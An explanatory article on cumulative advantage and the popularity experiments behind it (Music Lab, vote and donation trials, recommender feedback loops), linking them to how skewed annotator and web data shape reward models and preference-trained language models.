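# Cumulative advantage and whose preferences dominate language model training signals

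## How models learn preferences, and what cumulative advantage means

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. It learns its habits of wording and judgment from its training signal, which is any data used to teach it which text to produce or prefer. That signal includes web pages, users' votes and clicks, and paid annotators' comparisons of answers. These sources don't represent everyone equally. Some writers' words are copied across thousands of sites while other writers go unread, a few users cast a large share of the votes, and companies hire annotators only in some places.

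One possible reason why some people's preferences come to dominate is cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, in which having more of something, such as attention, helps one gain more of it faster. Where this affects the training signal, a model's preferences may partly reflect early luck. But a group can also dominate because it is large or because data collectors happened to sample it heavily, and it can be hard to tell from the finished data alone which explanation applies.

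### From web text to preference pairs

Developers train a model in several stages, and two matter most here. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make each next word more probable given the words before it. Text that occurs often therefore affects the parameters more than text that occurs once. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) explains why developers then train the model further. The people who wrote the text had very different goals and skills, and some of what they wrote is not worth imitating. If half the population believes a misconception, a model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers.

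Preference training does this selecting. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the pretrained model on good example answers. They then have it generate two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. The two answers and the person's choice, called the label, form a preference pair. The people (or, increasingly, models) who supply the labels are the annotator pool. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on these methods, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices, partly because people can tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one. Answers in mathematics and code can often be checked automatically. Preference pairs matter most where no such check exists, as with tone, taste or the choice of what to emphasise.

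A reward model turns the pairs into scores. It is a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. The usual way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and links scores to choices by

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) gives it a 75% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities.

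The formula contains no term for who made the choice. If 75 of 100 annotators pick answer a, the best-fitting gap is 1.1, whether all 100 lean mildly towards a or 75 love it and 25 detest it. According to Lambert, that one number combines helpfulness, honesty, format and length with the annotator's culture and the interface used for the comparison.

Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They do not let it chase the score without limit. Writing π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model from which preference training starts, the objective is to maximise

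E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that π generates, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over π's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for text resembling its training data, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

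This objective has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, one can rewrite it as a constant minus β times the divergence between π and one particular distribution, and that divergence is smallest, namely zero, when the two coincide. The distribution is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Real training runs only approximate this optimum, but it shows where an advantage can enter. At the optimum, the odds of answer a over answer b equal the reference model's odds multiplied by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). Suppose the reference model produces both answers equally often and 75% of annotators prefer a. With β = 1, the trained model produces a three times as often as b, which matches the annotators' split. With β = 0.5 the odds are 9 to 1, and with β = 0.1 they are 59,049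 to 1, so the model almost never produces b.

The reference model's odds also affect the result. If it produced b ten times as often as a, then at β = 1 the trained model still favors b by 10 to 3, even though most annotators rejected it. At β = 0.1, b almost disappears. A large β therefore preserves the lead an answer had from pretraining, while a small β magnifies the lead it got from the labels, but neither effect explains how that lead arose.

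### Merton on credit in science

The study of cumulative advantage, in which a lead grows by itself, owes much to the sociology of science. Robert K. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists receive too much credit and unknown ones too little. "The world is peculiar in this matter of how it gives credit," one physicist told Zuckerman. Merton named the pattern after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more.

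Merton looked mainly at papers with several authors and discoveries that two people made independently. These cases are useful because the work is roughly the same and only the reputations differ. In one anecdote that comes close to an experiment, a committee of the British Association rejected a manuscript that was missing Lord Rayleigh's name as the work of a crank. When the committee learned who had written it, they found merit in it.

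Unequal credit for equal work becomes self-reinforcing only when credit brings the resources to earn more of it. Merton argued that recognition brings better facilities, that centres with a record of success attract larger grants, and that their prestige draws promising students, whose later success adds to the prestige. Six American universities that awarded 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences had trained 69% of the doctoral graduates who went on to win Nobel prizes. This fits a self-reinforcing process, but it would also arise if those universities were good at picking talented students.

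Twenty years later, Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* defined cumulative advantage as a process in which initial advantages bring further ones, so that gaps widen until countervailing processes dampen them. The evidence by then was suggestive and somewhat mixed. Stephen Cole had found that physics papers by better-known authors gained recognition faster than others of about equal quality, judged by later citations. Paul Allison and John Stewart had compared some two thousand American scientists at different career ages and found more inequality among the older ones, in both publications and citations. But when Allison, J. Scott Long and Tad Krauze followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists over time, they found that inequality grew with age in publications but not in citations.

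Network science has a formal version of the idea, called preferential attachment. In the model of Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, each newcomer to a network links to an existing member with a probability proportional to the links that member already has. More generally, an item with x links may gain new ones at a rate proportional to x^γ. Perc (2014) explains in *The Matthew effect in empirical data* that γ = 1 produces a few large hubs and a long tail of small items, a smaller γ produces milder inequality, and with γ above 1 a single item eventually takes nearly all the links. Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues (2017), in *Simon’s fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage*, studied a related model in which each arrival either founds a new group, with probability ρ, or copies a randomly chosen existing element. The first group ends up about 1/ρ times as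 large as the general pattern would predict, or a hundred times as large if one arrival in a hundred founds a new group. They found a similar lead in citations to research on "scale-free networks", where Barabási and Albert's founding paper had almost ten times the citations that the trend among 692 later papers implied, though a founding paper may also deserve more citations.

### An urn in which neither colour is better

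In real examples of cumulative advantage, it is nearly always possible that the winner was better. The Pólya urn rules this out. You start with one red ball and one blue ball in an urn, then repeatedly draw a ball at random and return it along with a new ball of the same colour.

The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. If that is red too, the third is red with probability 3/4. After two draws, the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) proves that after n draws, every possible number of reds from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). The proof uses the fact that every sequence with k reds and n − k blues has probability k!(n − k)!/(n +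 1)!, whatever the order of the draws. Multiplying by the number of such sequences, n!/(k!(n − k)!), gives 1/(n + 1).

After 100 draws, then, 100 reds are exactly as likely as 50. One colour makes up at least 75 of the draws in 52 of the 101 equally likely outcomes, so results this lopsided occur about half the time, even though the colours differ only in name. With 100 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of getting the same side 75 or more times is below one in a million.

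Early draws have the most influence. If the first two are red, the expected long-run share of red is 3/4. If two extra reds come after a hundred evenly split draws, the expected share moves only from 50% to 51%. The share settles towards a fixed value in each run, but that value differs between runs. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) notes that economists call this lock-in. The process can occur even if no one prefers what is popular. *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016) gives the example of a tree-shaped network in which each newcomer attaches to an existing member chosen uniformly at random. The sizes of its branches still evolve as a Pólya urn, because a bigger branch offers more places to attach.

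In the standard urn, a lead grows in absolute terms, but on average it does not grow as a share. An urn that starts with three red balls and one blue has an expected red share of 75% after any number of draws. Early luck has a lasting effect on the shares, but the leader's share grows systematically only if the feedback is stronger than proportional. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes the case in which the chance of drawing a colour rises sufficiently faster than its count, for instance with the square of the count. From some point on, every draw is the same colour. Whether feedback on a real platform is weaker than proportional, proportional or stronger is an empirical question, and the answer affects whether a leader's share tends to grow.

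A small change to the rule can also remove the lock-in. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. Pemantle reports that the shares then always return to one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. But the return can be extremely slow. With nine balls of the drawn colour to one of the other, halving an early imbalance takes about 32 times as many draws as have already happened. With 1,000 to one, it takes roughly 2^500 times as many, which is too many to happen in practice.

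### Numbers, selection and compounding

Suppose a developer has 100 labels comparing short answers with long ones, and 75 of them favour the short answer. That count could have arisen in three quite different ways.

If 75 of 100 preference labels favor short answers, there are at least three possible explanations. Three-quarters of the model's users may like short answers, and the developer asked a fair sample of them. Users may instead be evenly divided, but the developer selected 75 of the 100 annotators from the group that likes brevity. Or the preference may have compounded: users had no settled preference, but the labels were votes on a public site that displays the running score, the first few voters happened to choose short answers, and later voters followed. Only compounding is cumulative advantage, but a reward model fitted to the 100 labels comes out the same in all three cases.

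The labels alone are not enough to tell them apart. A full census of users would again find 75% for short answers if numbers were the cause, and 50% if it was selection. If the site could be restarted several times, compounding would make the winner change from run to run; the Music Lab experiments tested this with songs. Where reruns are impossible, the next best evidence is a record over time, showing whether items that already have more also gain faster. Very unequal totals are not enough because, as Perc points out, many other processes generate the same heavy-tailed distributions. Even a record over time can mislead, since a better answer will also tend to be ahead and to gain faster.

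The two faults need different remedies. If the imbalance comes from selection, the developer can recruit differently or reweight the judgments, counting each one from the over-represented group as two-thirds and each one from the other group as two, so that both groups contribute 50. If the imbalance reflects the groups' actual numbers, either change would make the data describe the users less accurately. The labels are already accurate in that case, and the problem is that a quarter of users get answers they do not want. The developer can give those users different answers or decide openly that a minority should count for more than its size, but correcting the sample cannot settle that choice.

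Reweighting groups does little against compounding, because even voters who perfectly mirror the population may be influenced by the displayed score as much as by their own taste. It helps more to hide the score until a person has chosen, show answers in random order, or regularly direct attention to answers that are behind, much as Friedman's urn adds balls of the other colour. It also helps to make these changes early, before a hundred draws have fixed the share.

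## What experiments show about popularity and quality

One colour in the urn can take a large lead because nothing distinguishes the colours. A lucky start may matter much less on a real website, where songs and comments differ and people have tastes. Researchers have tested this by running the same market several times and by giving randomly chosen items a small head start.

### Eight runs of one music chart

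For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by bands they had almost certainly never heard of. Most visitors came from a site popular with American teenagers. Each picked a song from a menu, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it. A fifth of the visitors, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where the menu also showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences between worlds beyond sampling noise had to come from visitors responding to earlier visitors' downloads.

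The independent group supplied the measure of quality. Its members could not copy each other, so a song's share of their downloads reflects how much this population liked it. "Quality" in these experiments nearly always means only what people choose when they cannot see what others chose. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, use the more accurate term "appeal."

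The experiment had two versions, with about 7,000 people in each. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song first in the eight worlds and in random order for the independent group. With the grid, visitors to the eight worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the song that was currently most popular and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. With the sorted column, these figures were almost 50% and about 5%.

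To measure inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient. If mᵢ is song i's share of all downloads and there are S songs, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S),

which is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song has everything. With the grid, G was 0.24 in the independent group and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds. With the sorted column, it was 0.19 in the independent group and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the worlds. Even the most equal of the sorted worlds was more unequal than any of the unsorted ones.

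The eight worlds could all have produced the same lopsided chart, so the researchers measured unpredictability separately. For each song, they averaged the difference between its shares in two worlds over all 28 pairs of worlds, then averaged the results over all songs. As a baseline, they repeatedly split the independent group in half at random and compared the halves in the same way. In both versions, the worlds differed from one another more than the halves did (p < 0.01). Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the sorted column than with the grid, though this difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

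Quality still mattered. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The market share of the best songs was also the hardest to predict.

The counts seem to have affected which songs people listened to more than what they thought of the songs they heard. Salganik and colleagues report in their supplementary material that the median visitor listened to only one song. In the version with the sorted column, people downloaded 40% of the songs they listened to in the eight worlds and 38% in the independent group. Salganik and Watts later repeated this version with 2,930 older and more international participants, who listened to about twice as many songs each. Inequality was similar, but the outcomes varied less between worlds, although there were only two worlds to compare. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept good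 songs from being overlooked.

The sorted column also combined two things that the independent group didn't see, download counts and a ranking that put popular songs at the top of the page. Some of the extra inequality would probably have appeared even if the site had sorted the songs by downloads and hidden the counts, because people start at the top of a list.

### Turning the chart upside down

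If popularity reinforces itself strongly enough, a false popularity chart should become the real one. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested this in the same kind of market with 12,207 participants. Once a chart had formed from real downloads, they inverted it in two worlds. They swapped the download counts and positions of the first and last songs, then the second and second-last, and so on through all 24 pairs. New downloads were then added to the false counts.

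For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered. The inversion also weakened the link between appeal and popularity. People downloaded fewer songs overall, as one would expect if the chart led them to songs they liked less.

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalyzed these data by comparing the songs pair by pair. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the inversion had put the less appealing song ahead. In all 20, the more appealing song then won a larger share of new downloads than of the displayed counts, so the false lead was shrinking when the experiment ended. The song that had been first before the inversion started at the bottom of a page that visitors had to scroll. Among the second half of participants, it beat the song that had been last by 99 downloads to 58 in one world, and by 75 to 74 in the other.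 Van de Rijt treats both results as recoveries, but the second is effectively a tie between the most and least popular songs on the original chart, so much of the distortion remained.

### One random vote

Music Lab was an artificial market with no advertising, no critics and only 48 products, but Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran an experiment on a working news site whose users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave more than 100,000 new comments one up-vote, one down-vote or no vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that the up-vote raised a comment's final score by 25%. The down-vote led to more down-votes, but according to the review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, it also led to more up-votes, apparently from users who thought the comment deserved better. These comments finished slightly higher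 than untouched ones, but the difference was not significant.

An early up-vote could raise the final score by attracting unusually generous voters or by making the same voters more generous. The team could partly separate these possibilities because they observed the same users many times. The random votes led more people to vote, but there was little sign that they attracted a different kind of person, and the proportion of up-votes changed within groups of similar users. Taylor concludes that a change of opinion accounts for at least a significant part of the effect.

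That site listed comments in order of time, so an extra vote could not move a comment up the page, but Reddit uses scores to decide what people see first. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a program on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014 that randomly gave an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote to each of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. The program recorded their scores four days later, and the researchers subtracted its vote. For posts, one up-vote raised the average final score by 11% and the chance of reaching 2,000 points by about 25%, while one down-vote lowered the average by 5%. For comments, an up-vote made no significant difference to the average, but a down-vote lowered it by 37%.

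These averages depend heavily on a few very successful items. Most posts finished with a score of 2 or less, whichever treatment they got, so an 11% higher average does not mean the typical post gained 11%. The comment results are also somewhat suspect. With equal odds of each treatment, each group should have contained about 32,200 comments, give or take a few hundred, but 35,704 comments got an up-vote, 31,830 got a down-vote and 28,952 got neither. Chance would almost never produce gaps that large, so something else must have affected which comments went into which group, and it may have affected their scores too. The groups of posts were properly balanced.

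Still, a difference in visibility could plausibly explain why users corrected down-votes on one site and not on the other, since people can only defend a comment they have seen. On the site that Muchnik and colleagues studied, a down-voted comment stayed where it was. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, and Glenski and Weninger think that in large discussions a single down-vote was sometimes enough to push a comment out of view. They also attribute most of the benefit of an up-vote on posts to greater visibility. The two sites differed in other ways too (only one had a network of friends), so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

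### Gifts of early success

Voting is free and takes little effort, and people might imitate others less when money or effort is involved. Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil (2014) handed out early success in four online communities. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) lists these as the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org. On Kickstarter, the researchers selected projects that had not yet received any money and randomly gave each zero, one or four donations. Gaskell, in *Success breeds success with crowdfunding*, reports that 39% of the projects without a gift later attracted donations, compared with 70% of those that got one.

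The size of the gift mattered much less. According to van de Rijt's later reanalysis, projects that started with four donations went on to collect 8.16 times as many as projects that started with none, but only 1.91 times as many as those that started with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. On Epinions, reviews with four initial positive ratings gained 1.19 times as many further ones as reviews with none, and 0.91 times as many as reviews with one. If feedback were proportional, as in the standard Pólya urn, four initial donations or ratings should have led to about four times as many further ones as a single one did. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a summary from University College London, also reports that doubling the funding did not double the success. The gifts also had no detectable effect on how many Kickstarter projects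 reached their funding goal.

However, *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025) notes that in all four communities the gift multiplied the rate of later success by a factor that stayed mostly stable over time. Recipients could therefore keep their early lead for a long time, but it did not compound.

The evidence on petitions was weaker. The original test on 200 Change.org petitions found that extra signatures had no significant effect on the rate of signing. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues tried again in *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, using 400 petitions that differed only in tightly controlled ways and varying the number of added signatures more widely. This time, the more signatures they added to a petition, the more it attracted. The effect was real but small, and they concluded that signature counts may play only a minor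 part in how such campaigns turn out.

### Whether popularity corrects itself

Van de Rijt (2019) argues that weak feedback of this kind usually lets the better option win eventually. A less-liked option can keep its lead only if newcomers choose it at least as often as their predecessors did. Suppose only 15% of people would choose A over B without seeing any counts, but by chance 95% of the first choosers picked A. If newcomers give equal weight to their own taste and to the count, 55% of them choose A. This is herding, but because 55% is less than 95%, A's displayed share falls and the next group has less reason to choose it.

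To generalize this, let q be the proportion who would choose A without seeing any counts, s the displayed share of A, and w the weight that people give to the display. The chance that the next person chooses A is then

(1 − w)q + ws.

Unless w is 1, this equals s only when s = q, so the displayed share drifts towards what people would have chosen on their own, wherever it started. If w is 1, everyone copies and the process is a Pólya urn. As in Friedman's urn, the return can be very slow. The remaining error after n choices is proportional to n^−(1−w), so halving it takes four times as many choices if w is 0.5, and about a thousand times as many if w is 0.9. The straight-line formula is also an assumption. If people ignore small leads but give in to large ones, a large enough lead could sustain itself.

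Van de Rijt looked for such self-sustaining leads in six earlier sets of experiments and found none. In Solomon Asch's conformity studies, people said which of three lines matched another line after hearing a group of actors answer. Participants repeated a wrong answer 37% of the time when the whole group had given it, but only 9% of the time when one member had answered correctly. In another experiment, participants earned money for guessing which of two urns a ball came from, and copying a large majority was often rational. Yet when about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, only 77% of people followed the majority, and when 64% were wrong, 57% did.

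The original Music Lab data fit the same pattern fairly well. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the song rankings in each half with those in the independent group. In the unsorted worlds, the correlation rose from 0.57–0.69 in the earlier half to 0.73–0.81 in the later half, about the same as the 0.79 expected if people chose independently. It also rose in seven of the eight sorted worlds. In the remaining one, it fell from 0.52 to 0.46, and a song that did not do especially well elsewhere stayed ahead of the favourite of all the other worlds.

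None of those experiments ran long enough to show where the process would end, so van de Rijt ran a longer one. Online workers answered seven two-option questions on subjects such as wallpaper, music and fictional election candidates. Across all versions of the experiment, 5,068 people took part. In a control group that saw no counts of earlier choices, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option, A. The main group saw counts that started with false figures giving A about 93% of choices, for example 120 to 8. The first hundred people chose A about half the time, the next hundred somewhat less, and the rest consistently favoured B. Over the whole run, A's share averaged 39% across the seven questions, compared with 37% in the control group.

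This is good evidence that a false count alone rarely fools people for long, but the design favoured correction. Everyone saw both options side by side, whereas a visitor to Music Lab had 48 songs to choose from and usually tried one. The workers earned a dollar whatever they answered, so some may have clicked through without paying attention to the counts. Van de Rijt's claim is also about which option leads, not by how much. He accepts that social influence can greatly exaggerate a real difference in quality, as it did in the sorted Music Lab worlds, so the size of a lead is still a misleading measure of how strongly people prefer an option.

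### When popularity decides what people see

Van de Rijt also ran a version with 550 participants in which popularity limited people's choices. For each new entry, the software looked up what two random predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the software recorded that option again. The participant chose only if the two predecessors differed. Option A again started with about 93%, and this time it locked in on two of the seven questions.

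It is easy to see why correction is so much harder here. If A's share is s, and a proportion p of the people who get a choice pick A, the next entry is A with probability

s² + 2s(1 − s)p.

With s at 93% and p at 40%, this comes to about 92%. Most people who can choose are choosing B, but the count barely changes. If p rises above one half, A's share grows until B disappears. This happened with two questions. On the election question, 54% of people given a choice picked A, compared with 40% of the control group. On a question about environmental measures, the figures were 55% and 31%. Social influence turned a minority preference into a slim majority, and restricted exposure then increased A's share until B disappeared.

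Real websites rarely hide the alternatives this completely. A sorted list hides them only partly, since people can still reach everything by scrolling. The best songs in the inverted chart climbed back partly because neighbouring positions get almost equal attention, so a song could overtake its rivals one place at a time. A cut-off, such as Reddit's top 200 comments, is closer to van de Rijt's restricted version for the items below it.

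How well a popularity count reflects preferences therefore depends on how the items and counts are displayed. If people vote before they see the count and are equally likely to see every item, the count is a direct sample of the voters' tastes. If they see the count first but can easily consider every option, the ranking becomes fairly reliable after many choices, although early counts may be badly wrong and chance may determine the order of nearly equal items. A count is least informative when it also determines which items people see, especially if there are many items and each person tries only a few.

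Salganik and Watts measured this for Music Lab by predicting every song's market share in a sorted world. Their baseline was the guess that all 48 songs would do equally well. Knowing the independent group's choices reduced the error by only 16%, or by 38% in the replication, where people listened to more songs. They then used the chart from a sorted world in one population to predict a sorted world in the other. This reduced the error by 2% in one direction and increased it by 3% in the reverse direction. Even the other population's independent choices predicted market share better than its popularity chart did.

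## How ranking systems turn exposure into apparent preference

The Music Lab charts were a poor guide to taste partly because they influenced which songs people heard. Search engines, online shops and social feeds have the same problem, because they rank items partly by past responses and people mostly respond to items near the top. If a developer treats those responses as preferences, whether to improve the ranking or to train a language model, the data will partly reflect the site's earlier rankings.

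### Seeing comes before clicking

To click on an item, a person has to notice it and then want it. The standard model multiplies the two probabilities:

P(click) = P(seen at this position) × P(liked if seen).

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) describes a model in which each position in a ranking has its own probability of being seen. Eye-tracking studies support this model, finding that people look at the top of a results page more than the bottom. Researchers call this tendency position bias.

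*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates an item's visibility at position n with the curve n^−0.8, which approximates the effect of rank on real clicks. If everyone sees the item in first place, 57% see the second, 42% the third, 33% the fourth and 28% the fifth. Suppose 50% of the people who see item A like it and click, as do 70% of those who see item B. With A in first place and B in fifth, 1,000 visitors will click A about 500 times and B about 193 times (1,000 × 0.276 × 0.7). Even if everyone who saw B liked it, B would get only 276 clicks.

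A site that knows how many people saw each item can divide the item's clicks by that number and recover the 50% and the 70%. This is the idea behind inverse propensity weighting. However, people may also click on the top result because they trust the ranking. If 100 visitors who didn't like A clicked on it anyway, A would have 600 clicks, and the correction would put its appeal at 60% instead of 50%. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) uses a model that includes this "trust bias", and that model seems to fit real clicks better than one without it.

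### A ranking that learns from its own results

Now suppose the site reorders its list after every 1,000 visitors by the number of clicks those visitors gave each item, and that 40% of people like each of the three items between A and B. Ignoring chance, B's 193 clicks exceed the 166 and 132 for the items in third and fourth place, so B moves up to third. There it gets 291 clicks, more than the 230 for the item in second place, so it moves up again. In second place B gets 402 clicks, but A gets 500, so B never reaches first place. B would have stayed in first place if it had started there.

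First place gets 1.74 times as many views as second place, so the second-place item can take over only if people like it more than 1.74 times as much as the leader. An item in fifth place needs to be only about 1.2 times as appealing as the one in fourth to overtake it. With this attention curve, the ranking is better at sorting the lower positions than at choosing the winner.

A's lead over B is an example of cumulative advantage. When van de Rijt's participants saw both options side by side, their own tastes gradually reduced the lead. Here, too few people see B for that to happen, though A's share of the clicks stops growing once the order settles.

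Real recommenders are more complicated than this. They usually predict each user's choices from the choices of similar users, and developers regularly retrain them on new data. But the new data still come mostly from people choosing among the items the previous version showed them.

### Simulating repeated retraining

Chaney and colleagues simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items appeared at every step, and each user picked one item based on its appeal and its position in the list. After ten start-up steps, the recommender retrained at each of the next 90 steps on everything users had chosen so far. They tested four common types of recommender and compared them with a random recommender and an ideal one that knew everyone's true tastes. The ideal recommender is an important baseline because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same things.

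Under all four common types of recommender, similar users' choices overlapped more than they did under the ideal recommender. The overlap kept growing with repeated retraining, without a matching gain in the value users got from their choices. When the recommender trained only once, the extra overlap was small and soon faded. The users who got the least value were generally those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. On average, users knew 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it, so ignorance of their own tastes can't explain much of this.

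Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real film ratings by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. They ran three recommenders for 20 rounds, each time adding some of the recommended films to users' histories and retraining. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three, and the recommendations covered less of the catalogue.

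In the simulation of film recommendations, women made up 28% of the users and had supplied 25% of the ratings. Over 20 rounds, the mix of genres in women's histories moved towards the original mix for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. Men's histories changed less. The initial imbalance came from numbers or selection, and the feedback loop then added to it. But the simulated users accepted films based only on their position in the list, so they couldn't reject a film that didn't suit them. The simulation shows how a system's record of people's tastes can drift even if their actual tastes stay the same, but it probably exaggerates how fast this happens.

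*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent simulation, in which users sometimes ignored the recommender. It used Amazon purchase histories and listening histories from the music site Last.fm. By the end, users who followed recommendations more often had more varied histories. Over time, though, each user's choices became less varied under every recommender tested. Demand often became more concentrated on popular items, but this depended on the recommender and the dataset. How often users followed recommendations mainly affected how varied their choices were to begin with, and had less effect on the later decline. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from how the simulated users chose for themselves, since 40% of the items they considered were already popular with users overall.

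### What happens on live platforms

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) warns that even small distortions compound over time in a closed loop. Data from live platforms support parts of this account but also suggest that a better recommender can make popular items less dominant.

On Reddit's r/popular feed, which shows everyone the same ranked list of posts, rank and engagement appear to reinforce each other. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the feed's top 100 posts every two minutes for 11 months in 2022 and 2023, then analysed a random 10,000 of them. If a post had twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes, its odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later were 161% higher. Posts nearer the top also gained comments faster, even after adjusting for their age and earlier activity. The analysis can't fully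 separate the effect of position from that of quality, since better posts would attract more votes and comments anyway. The feed also favours new posts. Doubling a post's age cut its odds of staying in the top 50 by 39%, and the average post spent only about six hours in the top 100. A lead therefore has little time to compound, although the votes it attracts remain on the post.

An experiment on a large short-video platform gives more direct evidence that a lack of exposure can hide a preference. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a sleep campaign that promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to rest. The platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after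 the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had rarely shown some of these users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they liked such videos and kept showing them other things. The boost supplied that evidence, and the recommender then showed them more related videos. New habits might explain some of the lasting effect, but the change in recommendations fits their explanation well. The users may not have been better off, since the campaign was meant to get them to go to bed.

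Netflix has tested how improving its recommender affects popular titles. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all Netflix employees, report a 60-day experiment on 8.5 million subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the existing recommender, while the other got each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements reduced the concentration of recommendations by 5.7% and of viewing by 1.2%, where concentration is the sum of every title's squared share. The most popular 5% of titles lost some of their share to moderately popular ones, but the less popular half of the catalogue barely gained. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%.

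Aridor and colleagues argue that recommenders fall back on popular titles when they have too little evidence about the others. A better algorithm can learn more from the same evidence, but there is still too little for the least popular titles. Another analysis of Netflix data, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), estimates that most of the extra viewing from recommendations comes from matching titles to users, and less from exposure alone. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found that personalized recommendations at a news publisher favoured popular articles less than the existing system did.

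These results suggest that popularity bias depends a lot on system design. But Netflix compared a new recommender with a slightly older one, and the publisher's existing system put heavy weight on popularity. Neither test measured how much bias remained relative to what people would choose if they saw every item equally often.

### Users with unusual tastes

Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, looked at how popularity bias affects different users of MovieLens. They counted a film as popular if it was in the top 20% by number of ratings. The "niche" users were the fifth of users with the lowest proportion of popular films in their histories, and the "blockbuster-focused" users were the fifth with the highest. For each group, the team calculated

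ΔGAP = (GAP_r − GAP_p) / GAP_p,

where GAP_p is the average popularity of the films in users' histories and GAP_r is the average popularity of the films recommended to them. Apart from a random recommender, every algorithm they tested recommended films that were more popular than the ones users had rated. The increase was largest for niche users.

Part of this difference is arithmetic. If everyone got the same list with an average popularity of 0.3, ΔGAP would be 2 for a user whose history averaged 0.1 and only 0.5 for a user whose history averaged 0.2. But niche users also seem to get worse recommendations by other measures. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) found that, with most algorithms, readers with niche or varied tastes got less accurate recommendations, mostly of popular books. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021)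 found that recommendations matched even blockbuster fans' interests poorly, and niche users' interests much worse.

Recommendations for niche users may be worse because few other people had rated the same films, and these algorithms depend on finding users with overlapping histories. A lack of data about niche users is a less likely reason, since they had rated more films than anyone else in the MovieLens data.

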